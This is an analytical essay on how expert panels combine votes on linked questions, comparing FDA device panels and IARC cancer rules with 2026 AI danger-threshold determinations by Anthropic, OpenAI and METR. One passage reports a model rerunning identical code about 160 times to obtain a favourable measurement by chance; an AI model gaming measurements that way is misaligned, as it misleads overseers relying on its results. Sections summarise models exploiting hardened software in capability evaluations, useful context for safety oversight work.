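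None of this should be a problem for a danger panel, which would have only 32 sets of answers to score for the cybersecurity threshold. In the profile that introduced that threshold, where two panelists say "crossed" by different routes and the third says "not crossed", three sets tie again with a total disagreement of 4. In one set the model crosses the threshold by the exploit route, in another it crosses by the strategy route, and in the third it crosses by neither.

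## How medical-device and cancer-hazard panels vote on linked questions

A panel does not have to reconcile its answers to linked questions if someone else will. When the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults outside experts about a medical device, they can vote separately on whether it is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then makes the decision. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, instead has its experts grade several kinds of evidence and combine the grades by written rules.

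### Three votes on a device

In August 2023, an FDA panel voted on Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral, a catheter that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the arteries to the kidneys. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) gives the counts. At the same two-day meeting, the panel voted on a rival device, ReCor's Paradise, and SCAI, a society of heart-catheter specialists, reported those votes. An earlier panel voted in October 2014 on Watchman, an implant that seals off a pouch in the heart where clots can form. Boston Scientific's press release *FDA Advisory Committee Panel Votes In Favor Of The WATCHMAN™* (2014) gives the first and last Watchman results below. For the middle one, Citeline's *Another Advisory Panel For Watchman Yields Another Mixed Result* reported that a majority did not believe the data proved the device effective.

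| Device | Safe? | Effective? | Do benefits outweigh risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symplicity Spyral | yes, 13–0 | yes, 7–6 | **no, 6–7**, 1 abstention |
| Paradise | yes, unanimous | yes, 8–3, 1 abstention | **yes, 10–2** |
| Watchman | yes, 12–0 | no | **yes, 6–5**, 1 abstention |

The Spyral panel had 13 regular voters, who split 6–6 on the last question with one abstention. The chair broke the tie by voting no.

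The Spyral panel found the device safe and effective and then turned it down, which resembles a doctrinal paradox but has a different cause. At least one panelist who accepted both conditions did not vote yes on the third question. All 13 panelists called the device safe, so if the third question had simply meant "safe and effective", each panelist's verdict would have matched their answer on effectiveness, and the verdict would have passed 7–6.

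The Paradise votes break the "and" pattern in the other direction. Ten panelists voted that the benefits outweighed the risks, but only eight had voted that the device was effective. At most one of the two extra votes came from the panelist who abstained on effectiveness, so at least one panelist voted that the device was not shown to work but that its benefits outweighed its risks. The Watchman result looks similar but is weaker evidence, because six yes votes out of twelve is only half the panel.

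These panelists did not necessarily make a logical error. The third question depends on how large the benefits and risks are, which the first two do not cover. The Spyral panel agreed that the drop in blood pressure was modest, smaller than one drug would produce, and most members either doubted that it would last or were unsure. A panelist could accept that the device works and still think the effect is too small to justify the procedure.

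The questions also have different standards of proof. For Spyral, the first two questions were whether there was "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, while the third was only whether the benefits outweighed the risks. A panelist who thinks a very safe device has a 60 percent chance of working might vote no on effectiveness and still vote yes on the third question.

A danger panel could create the same gap by accident if it asks whether the evidence establishes each condition, but then asks whether the panel can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A panelist could consistently vote no on every condition and still refuse to rule out a crossing. If the questions use different standards, votes may appear to conflict only because of the wording.

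### What the agency did with the votes

The FDA is not obliged to follow its panels but typically does, according to Reuters' *FDA panel offers mixed view on Boston Scientific Watchman device* (2014). It approved both Spyral and Watchman. If it had approved only devices that the panels voted both safe and effective, it would have approved Spyral and refused Watchman, whereas following the votes on benefits and risks would have reversed both decisions.

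In both cases the agency changed the terms on which the panel had voted. Medtronic had proposed its device for patients whose blood pressure was "uncontrolled" despite medication or who tolerated medication poorly. The panel objected that neither term was defined and that the trials had not studied such patients. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record (2023), the agency approved the device on November 17, twelve weeks after the vote, as an addition to other treatment when drugs and lifestyle changes do not adequately control blood pressure. It dropped the separate mention of patients who tolerate drugs poorly. The FDA approval order also addressed the panel's doubts about how long the effect lasts by requiring Medtronic to keep following the participants in its two main trials.

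Watchman was a harder case because its trial results were mixed. In the second of its two trials, 13 of 269 patients assigned to the device had a stroke caused by a clot, compared with 1 of 138 assigned to the blood thinner warfarin, according to FDA's *WATCHMAN Left Atrial Appendage (LAA) Closure Technology*. But deaths from cardiovascular or unexplained causes were less common with the device, at 8 of 269 compared with 7 of 138. NEJM's *FDA Panel Gives Cautious Endorsement to Novel Boston Scientific Device* (2014) reported that the panel wanted the device to be available, with significant restrictions. Citeline likewise said the narrow yes depended on an assumption that the FDA and the company would agree on a more restrictive use. The agency approved Watchman on March 13, 2015, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for a later version of the implant.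 It limited the device to patients with an appropriate reason to seek an alternative to warfarin.

A panel that applies a danger threshold has less room for this kind of compromise. The threshold concerns what a model can do, and restricting who may use the model does not change that. It also leaves out benefits, which device panels weigh. A panelist who votes "not crossed" because the model would also help defenders find flaws is answering something like the FDA's third question instead of applying the threshold.

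### What published counts reveal

When a panel votes separately on each question, outsiders can check how others describe the result. Boston Scientific announced that the panel had voted "in favor" of Watchman, while Reuters reported a "mixed view". A reader with all three votes can see why both descriptions are defensible.

Votes on linked questions also help show what changed from one panel to the next. The Watchman device went before three panels. After the first, in 2009, the FDA declined to approve it because of safety concerns (Waksman and Pendyala, 2015, *Overview of the Food and Drug Administration circulatory system devices panel meetings*). The second panel backed it almost unanimously, but the third, ten months later, backed it only narrowly, which The Hospitalist called a sharp contrast. By then every panelist accepted that the device was safe, but they disagreed about whether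 it was effective.

The evidence on that point had worsened. Under one of the second trial's two effectiveness goals, the device's event rate over 18 months could exceed warfarin's, but the upper end of the range estimated for the difference had to stay below 2.75 percentage points. It was 2.73 with the data from January 2013 and 3.42 by June 2014, when the device no longer met either goal. The overall verdicts alone would have shown that the panels' enthusiasm fell, but not that their doubts had moved from one condition to another.

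Vote totals still don't show how many members answered linked questions differently. In the Spyral vote, the person who abstained on the third question could have been the only one of the 13 regular voters whose answers to the second and third questions differed. The totals would be the same if all 13 had answered the two questions differently. This would have happened if the six who called the device ineffective voted that its benefits outweighed its risks, while six of the other seven voted no and one abstained. A reader needs each member's full set of answers to tell these cases apart.

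FDA panelists explain some of their votes in public. The Cardiovascular Business article *FDA panel votes not to endorse Medtronic renal denervation system* reports that the cardiologist Randal Starling voted yes on all three Spyral questions and cited an "unmet need" for treatment. His votes show that not every panelist switched answers between questions, but they rule out little else. A danger panel could do better by publishing a table of its members' answers, with names removed if members might face pressure from an employer.

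### Which procedure people prefer

The FDA can leave open how its three questions relate because the agency makes the final decision. A danger panel whose verdict is binding has to choose a procedure, and experiments suggest that people choose one partly for the result it will give.

Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, gave 1,092 people a story about seven administrators who must decide whether to move an employee to a new position that requires two qualities, such as being young and speaking three languages. Four of the seven think the employee has the first quality and four think the employee has the second, but only two think the employee has both. Participants saw these answers and then said whether they preferred a vote on each quality or a single vote on whether the employee has both.

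Across all versions of the story, about 44 percent preferred voting on the separate qualities, and the rest preferred the single vote or were neutral. When the two qualities were easy to combine, the share was 50 percent if the job was very desirable and 35 percent if nobody wanted it. Voting on the qualities meant that the employee would get the job, so people leaned toward whichever procedure gave the employee the better outcome. They also favored separate votes slightly more when the two qualities rarely occur together, as with youth and long management experience. Simplicity had the strongest influence. Most participants found the single vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

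A follow-up, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), tested whether the same person would switch procedures. In the first experiment, 260 people read that four of seven experts thought an employee was competent, four thought the employee was motivated, and two thought the employee was both. Sixty-one percent followed the votes on the separate traits and concluded that the employee was "competent and motivated". When all 260 later saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45 percent followed the trait votes.

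The second experiment used an "or" version with 244 other people. Three of the seven experts accepted each trait, and five accepted at least one. Here the vote on the overall verdict produced the yes, and 57 percent of participants followed it when the traits were good, compared with 44 percent when they were bad. In both experiments, changing the words was enough to change which procedure the majority followed.

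The participants were members of the public judging imaginary employees, and they always saw the favorable wording first, which may have affected the results. It is also unclear which verdict the effect would favor on a danger panel, since "not crossed" is lenient toward the developer but "crossed" is kinder to anyone the model might harm. Experts may also be prone to this tendency, and a panel that picks its procedure after seeing the votes is the most exposed to it.

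There is less evidence on other rules. In *Procedural preferences between majority and supermajority rules in judgment aggregation*, Sekiguchi surveyed members of a commercial research panel, who favored a supermajority rule more when its outcome differed from those of both majority procedures. The conference abstract reports no sample size or percentages, so this is only weak evidence that people might accept an outcome that neither majority procedure produces.

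The way a group discusses a case may matter as much as the way it votes. Bonnefon describes a 1991 experiment by Tatsuya Kameda in which some groups discussed the elements of a case and others discussed the overall verdict. Participants who had disagreed with the final judgment accepted it more readily, and changed their minds more, when they had discussed the elements. A developer that expects panelists to defend a verdict derived from votes on the conditions therefore has a practical reason to organize the discussion around those conditions too.

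### Combining grades at the cancer agency

IARC fixes its combination rules before its experts meet. Its Monographs program classifies chemicals, occupations and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. The Preamble to the Monographs, which IARC (2019) last amended in January of that year, divides the evidence into three streams: cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an agent acts on the body. These are the main rules, without the special cases:

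| Evidence in humans | Evidence in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | any | any | **carcinogenic** (Group 1) |
| limited or inadequate | sufficient | strong, in exposed people | **carcinogenic** (Group 1) |
| limited | sufficient | anything weaker | **probably carcinogenic** (Group 2A) |
| limited | less than sufficient | strong | **probably carcinogenic** (Group 2A) |
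| limited | less than sufficient | limited or inadequate | **possibly carcinogenic** (Group 2B) |
| inadequate | sufficient | limited or inadequate | **possibly carcinogenic** (Group 2B) |

Most combinations that the rules don't cover go into Group 3, "not classifiable". The test for Group 1 has the same form as Anthropic's research threshold, "F or (G and H)", although the Preamble says only that the second route "may" lead to Group 1.

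Volume 135 of the IARC Monographs used the second route to classify PFOA, an industrial chemical once widely used to make nonstick coatings. The experts graded the evidence in humans as limited, which is not enough by itself for Group 1. But they also found sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people, which together put PFOA in Group 1. If either of those two grades had been lower, the rules would have classified PFOA as "probably carcinogenic".

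A cancer-hazard panel can lower an agent's classification when strong evidence shows that a mechanism seen in animals does not operate in humans. If the evidence in humans is inadequate and the animal evidence is sufficient, this moves the agent from Group 2B to Group 3. Testers of AI models can make similar discoveries, for example that a supposedly hardened system had its defenses switched off. The AI thresholds list only positive conditions and have no separate place for such a finding, so each panelist has to decide which answers it affects.

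Combination rules don't remove the possibility of a doctrinal paradox. Here is an invented case with three experts:

| | Limited evidence in humans? | Sufficient evidence in animals? | Strong mechanistic evidence? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | no | **2A** |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | yes | **2A** |
| Expert 3 | no | no | no | **3** |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 | |

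Two of the three would classify the agent as probably carcinogenic, but the rules turn the majority grades into "possibly carcinogenic".

IARC's process is close to the premise-based procedure, but it relies mostly on discussion instead of voting. Specialists in each stream of evidence meet as a subgroup, review the studies and propose a grade. The full Working Group then reviews the grades, revises them if necessary, and adopts them. The chair uses the rules to propose an overall classification. The group aims for consensus, which the Preamble defines as broad agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity". The chair may poll the members when consensus isn't apparent.

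When specialists decide the conditions they know best, a few people could settle the verdict by rejecting one condition. The full group's review at IARC reduces this problem because a subgroup has to persuade colleagues from other fields. IARC also lets an expert with important knowledge and a conflict of interest join the discussion as an "invited specialist", but not take part in the evaluation. A danger panel could give the developer's own engineers the same role, since they may know the model best and have the most to lose from a "crossed" verdict.

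### Reasoned departures

The Preamble allows the Working Group to depart from the rules "exceptionally", after considering all the relevant findings, if it gives a clear rationale. The stated reason is that the framework may not cover every factor that matters to a particular case.

This is more disciplined than asking for a holistic judgment from the start, because readers can see what the rules imply and why the group chose something else. But if a simple majority of a danger panel could invoke the exception just because it disagreed with the derived verdict, the panel would in effect vote on the verdict alone, as it could with a preliminary vote on the method. A better exception would require the panel to name something that the conditions miss. For example, it might apply if the model crosses the threshold by a means that the text doesn't mention.

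IARC has a separate provision for disagreement about the science. The published evaluation follows the consensus, but it may summarize the alternative interpretations, the reasons for them and how much support each had. The agency withholds working drafts because it says they could misrepresent what the group eventually agreed. This protects members who change their minds during the meeting, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out that a majority favored a different classification, unless the group chooses to report this.

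A danger panel would have trouble copying IARC's pace. The agency announces the agents it will review about a year ahead, brings the experts together for about eight days and aims to publish the full volume about nine months later, although a summary appears within weeks. An AI developer might release several models in that time. IARC also relies mainly on published studies, which anyone can check, while much of the evidence about a new model comes from the developer's unpublished tests.

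IARC makes no recommendations about regulation, so its experts can classify an agent without deciding what anyone must do about it. They assess only whether the agent can cause cancer, and leave others to estimate the probability of harm at a given exposure. Danger thresholds for AI models also concern what a model can do, but a verdict that a model has crossed one triggers safeguards. This gives panelists a stronger reason to adjust their answers on the conditions to get the verdict they want.

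A yes-or-no verdict has no equivalent of IARC's Group 3. According to the Preamble, placing an agent in Group 3 is not a finding of safety and often means that the research has large gaps. A verdict of "not crossed" can allow a release whether the panel has good evidence that the model lacks the ability or merely too little evidence that the model has it. A panel that must answer yes or no could still record which of these was its reason.

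## How three AI determinations in 2026 combined verdicts

One determination in 2026 relied on a staff poll at Anthropic, another on a mix of tests and expert trials at OpenAI, and a third on a forecast at Anthropic. AI developers have nothing like the FDA's published vote counts or IARC's rules for combining grades.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it still used an older research threshold, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had planned to rule this out with automated tests, but the model did too well on them. In one test, the model used experimental tooling to speed up a piece of computer code 427-fold. The highest mark for that task was 300-fold, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic wrote in the system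 card, its report on how it tested the model, that its determination therefore rested mainly on a poll of 16 technical staff.

The company deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, because its heaviest users might give a distorted picture. It asked whether better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with a probability above 50 percent. These were the first answers:

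| Answer | Staff members |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It said that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic counted answers to one overall question, which resembles the conclusion-based procedure. But the executives who made the determination used the poll only as advice, and Anthropic had not set a quota of yes answers. It wrote that it would expect a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of Anthropic's research areas.

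Without a quota, nobody outside the company can tell whether the follow-up changed the outcome. A majority of 16 is nine, so a majority vote would have put the model below the threshold both before and after the follow-up. If five yes answers were enough, the follow-up reversed the result. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asked how many yes answers would have forced Anthropic to act, and whether it was more than one.

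How strongly five yes answers out of 16 suggest that a model has crossed the threshold depends on how often staff say yes to a model below it. Suppose each staff member, answering independently, would say yes 40 percent of the time to a model over the threshold and 10 percent of the time to a model below it. Five yes answers would then be about 12 times as likely if the model had crossed. A majority vote would detect only 14 percent of crossings, while a quota of five would detect 83 percent and raise a false alarm for 2 percent of models below the threshold. But if people misread the question so often that 30 percent say yes to a model below the threshold, five yes answers would be weak evidence that the model had not crossed.

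So it was reasonable for Anthropic to ask the five what they had meant. Several had also given answers that were hard to reconcile. For example, someone might have said that the model could replace a junior researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task, even with human help. Theorists of judgment aggregation assume that each panelist is consistent, but some of these respondents apparently weren't. Anthropic reported that their verdicts changed, though someone with such answers could instead have kept the verdict and revised the answer about week-long tasks.

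Anthropic questioned only these five, who had answered yes, so its follow-up could lower the count of yes answers but not raise it. If each of the other eleven had a one-in-ten chance of having imagined a harder threshold than the real one, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one of them did.

The 16 may not have been answering quite the same question, either. Anthropic says the answers were about an entry-level researcher in each respondent's own domain. If respondents read the question that way, the poll was closer to specialists each judging a separate condition than to a panel voting on one verdict. Two people who say the model can already do junior work in their area don't contradict eleven who say it can't in theirs. A natural rule would then require a yes from nearly every area, which fits Anthropic's remark about "most or all" of them. Under that rule, though, a model could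 automate a good part of the company's junior research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic does not report which areas the five worked in.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

Anthropic also used the poll in a February 2026 report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument. Anthropic gave METR the poll's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which is public. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

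METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the answer options among its more serious objections. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the result would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 people had put the chance at 45 percent. The first answers were no more precise. If "already possible" also means a chance above 50 percent, the average estimate could have been anywhere from about 16 to 66 percent.

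This matters because Anthropic was trying to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. As thezvi argues, someone who puts the chance at 10 percent hasn't ruled it out, and the first model to cross might get few answers above 50 percent. METR recommended adding an option for "very unlikely", such as below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

METR also doubted that staff could answer the question well, because its earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it skeptical of such self-reports. It especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tooling.

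METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. The wording of the poll might also have pushed staff toward reassuring answers. Staff read in its opening line that the poll was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

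One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that it was inaccurate to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold. A correct summary would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR left this objection out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

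Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It gave separate answers on the main steps of the argument, including these three:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | agree |

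METR accepted both the premise and the conclusion but left open whether the premise supports the conclusion. It doubted the link because AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. For instance, models might run every experiment while people still chose the overall direction.

These answers are consistent because METR had other grounds for the conclusion. It had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had largely automated any dangerous field of science. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. That is a harsh judgment of the report, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic decided badly in February, when there was no evidence yet from months of public use.

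METR's separate answers show that it agreed with Anthropic on the verdict but disagreed about whether the company had demonstrated it. If METR had voted only on the verdict, its vote would have looked like an endorsement of Anthropic's case.

### How Anthropic ran later assessments

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and polled 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of tooling improvements. This time Anthropic held no follow-up conversations, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers.

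The reported results rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, but in the earlier poll 5 of 16 people gave a high estimate in their first answers. The share giving a high estimate therefore barely changed, from 31 to 28 percent, and most of the apparent jump comes from the lack of a follow-up in the later poll. This comparison is rough because the earlier question was about a chance above 50 percent.

By April the threshold had also changed to "F or (G and H)", where F is that the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, G is that AI progress has doubled in speed, and H is that automated research is a substantial cause of the speedup. A poll about entry-level work can help rule out F but can't establish it, because a model that can replace junior researchers might still fall well short of replacing all researchers.

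The poll was even less suited to G. Respondents in February gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by 100 percent. Anthropic reckons that a productivity gain of that size falls far short of doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic wrote that its main reason for answering "not crossed" was its daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It called this a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, and admitted that the basis was "inherently difficult" to explain to others. To illustrate the basis, it published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times, trying to get a favorable measurement by chance.

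Anthropic reported no staff poll when it assessed the threshold for Claude Mythos 5 in June. It considered the two routes separately and rejected both. This resembles the premise-based procedure, but Anthropic published no count of individual answers on either route. For F, it again relied mostly on its own use of the model and drew examples of failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. For the other route, it used a combined index of benchmark scores, a set of automated tests and some internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It withheld most of the internal measures for competitive reasons.

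The reasons for rejecting the second route seem to have shifted between April and June:

| | April: Claude Mythos Preview | June: Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress accelerated? (G) | gains above the earlier trend | a jump of similar size, with no further acceleration |
| Is AI the cause? (H) | no, other factors explain the gains | AI helps, but far less than a doubling |

In April, Anthropic conceded that progress had sped up and mainly disputed the cause. In June, it put more weight on the lack of further acceleration. Yet it summed up the June finding as no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI, and said its grounds had not changed. That summary merges conditions G and H, so a reader can't tell which one failed. Separate answers would have made the next change easier to follow.

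METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tests were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR wanted more time and information for a more confident assessment.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI took 25 days to change its determination about GPT-6 Astra from one answer to the other. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It had reached that conclusion only the night before and called the evidence preliminary.

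By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but its training data might have included some of them. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. During this test, Astra found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

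The company began strengthening its safeguards in August, while the verdict was still undecided. This was sensible because people have less reason to slant their answers to trigger or prevent safeguards when a cautious default already applies. They may still care about the label, because it affects how soon and how widely the company can release the model.

### Hardened targets and the two cyber routes

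The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack real, well-protected software. The experts gave it a goal and standard tools. They could then supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. According to OpenAI, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the released version, and it succeeded 12 hours later. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

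In tests run by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

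OpenAI did not publish an answer for each condition of the threshold. A panelist who wanted to fill in the five answers might sort the evidence like this:

| Condition | OpenAI's expert trials | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| A: unknown flaws turned into working exploits | yes, on both targets | yes, on several kinds of product |
| B: many hardened systems | two described | no fully hardened target |
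| C: no human help | supervision only, plus a request to adapt the browser attack | no details |
| D: novel attacks, start to finish | complete break-ins on single products | 9 of 10 long attack tasks solved at least once |
| E: only a goal needed | an initial goal, source code and tools | no details |

The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI let Astra search the web and use up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular reported testing without public internet access. The targets differed too, and OpenAI does not say whether its "hardened" means the same as Irregular's "fully hardened".

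Success also counts for more than failure when the question is what a model can do. OpenAI treats all its test results as a lower bound, because better tools or longer runs might reveal more ability. On that view, two successes in the lab outweigh any number of failed attempts elsewhere. This is a good argument for A, which needs only a demonstration, but a weaker one for B, because the threshold requires "many" systems. OpenAI wrote that its targets included a browser and an operating system, but did not say how many others Astra attempted or how often it failed.

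Two careful panelists could therefore disagree about B. One might accept it, reasoning that a model able to break both a leading browser and an operating system could break many other hardened systems. Another might reject B, citing Irregular's result, and so rule out the exploit route. They could also disagree about C, depending on whether they count the request to adapt the browser attack as human intervention. A panelist who rejected B or C could still say "crossed" by the strategy route.

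OpenAI did not state which route Astra had taken. It wrote in its summary that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which fits the exploit route best. OpenAI presented its finding as a conclusion from all the evidence, so the determination is closest to the conclusion-based procedure. The company published no votes, and it described its experts as running and checking tests without reporting their views on the verdict. The published record does not show whether the experts agreed, or whether majority answers on the conditions would have led to the same finding.

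### Counting test results in biology

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI came closer to deciding by a vote across test results. It ran four tests of whether Astra could help with laboratory work and compared each score with an indicative level, mostly based on how well human experts did. Because Astra refuses many dangerous-looking questions, OpenAI also calculated what each score would be if every refusal counted as a success.

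| Test | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Indicative level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Three of the four adjusted scores exceeded their levels, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. Without the adjustment, the score on the test of hands-on knowledge falls below its level and the tests split 2–2. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished procedures have become too easy to be informative. If it dropped both, the remaining two would split 1–1.

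At the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, all of biological prediction, and Astra fell short on every one. Its closest result was 0.528, against a cutoff of 0.6. OpenAI set the cutoffs for three of the four tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, who did not vote on whether Astra had met them.

OpenAI did not say in its account of these results how many tests must exceed their levels. It wrote that it treated the model as High because three of the four tests did, and rejected Critical because none did. If the same quota applies to High and Critical, it could be one, two or three tests, but not four.

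The choice among these quotas can make a large difference. Suppose each test independently has an 80 percent chance of exceeding its level if the model is over the threshold, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't:

| Tests that must exceed their levels | Detection | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | over 99% | 59% |
| 2 of 4 | 97% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 82% | 3% |
| 4 of 4 | 41% | under 1% |

A cautious developer that didn't want to treat most harmless models as dangerous might choose a quota of two. These figures are too optimistic, though, because OpenAI's four High tests measure similar skills and would tend to be wrong together.

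The four tests also all measure roughly the same thing, whether the model knows how to fix laboratory problems, rather than the separate conditions of the High threshold. The threshold requires that the model's help enable people with only basic training to create a known threat, but no novices took part in these tests. OpenAI acknowledged that further studies of people working in real laboratories might change its conclusion. Counting the test results therefore settles at most one condition, and someone still has to judge the others.

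### Anthropic's November determination

Anthropic's third kind of evidence was a forecast. On November 2, 2026, the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. The same day, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told TechCrunch its current models had not crossed the threshold for automated research but its future models might soon. On November 10, the company announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. Zinner reported that the company based this on expectation rather than on its current models.

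The two statements can both be true, because G can hold if Anthropic merely "expects" a doubling. The company can therefore meet the threshold because of models it hasn't yet built, even if no existing model can do what the threshold describes.

The wording of the threshold may also have mattered. Anthropic's June summary of the second route required that "there is" a dramatic acceleration, for reasons that "likely" relate to automated research. The version in force since July requires only an expected acceleration and a plausible cause. If the June summary was accurate, both conditions became easier to meet. The models had also advanced, so it is hard to know how much of the change from "not crossed" to "crossed" came from the new wording. However, they had not advanced much by late July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall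 than Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, between the two November statements. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

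METR's estimate of past progress bears on both G and H. It doesn't settle G, because well-specified tasks are only part of what Anthropic's models do and the policy compares the pace with a somewhat different baseline. Still, one person could accept G because of METR's measurements and another because of the company's forecast.

That makes G a small "or" threshold inside the larger one, and a panel could split it. In this invented example, Panelist 1 trusts the measurements but not the forecast, Panelist 2 trusts the forecast but doubts that the measurements cover enough, and Panelist 3 trusts neither:

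| | Observed doubling? | Expected doubling? | G: either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | yes | no | **yes** |
| Panelist 2 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Panelist 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Majority | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 | **yes, 2–1** |

A panel would accept G if it voted on G as a whole, but reject it if it voted on the two parts separately. The record contains no evidence that the people at Anthropic were divided in this way. But the company based its finding on one of the two parts, and a panel that did the same would have to decide whether a majority must accept that part or only G.

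Anthropic's determination resembles the premise-based procedure only in that the company pointed to the part of the definition it thought it had met. The company gave grounds concerning the pace of progress (G) but did not make clear how it judged H. It also did not say how many people agreed, what rate of progress it expects, or how confident it is.

The confidence matters most, because "expects" could mean a 51 percent chance or near certainty. METR had made the same complaint about the February poll, where "unlikely" covered everything from 0 to 50 percent. Unlike a judgment about what "many" means, a forecast can eventually be checked against events. If the people who decide these questions each recorded a probability and a date, Anthropic could later check their accuracy and have some evidence of their competence before the next determination.

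## Who decides, and by what rule, under company frameworks and EU law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published who decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but neither company's written decision procedure includes a quorum or a voting rule. The European Union has a panel of outside experts that can issue an alert about a model on either of two grounds. Its members could agree to issue an alert without agreeing on which ground applies.

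### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a designee. That person makes all final decisions and can act without the group, though the board can reverse those decisions.

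Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve renewable one-year terms, and its chair. The only rule for settling the group's position is that the chair "makes any final decisions needed". This could mean that the chair breaks ties, or that the members advise and the chair decides alone. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework does not require a record of who disagreed.

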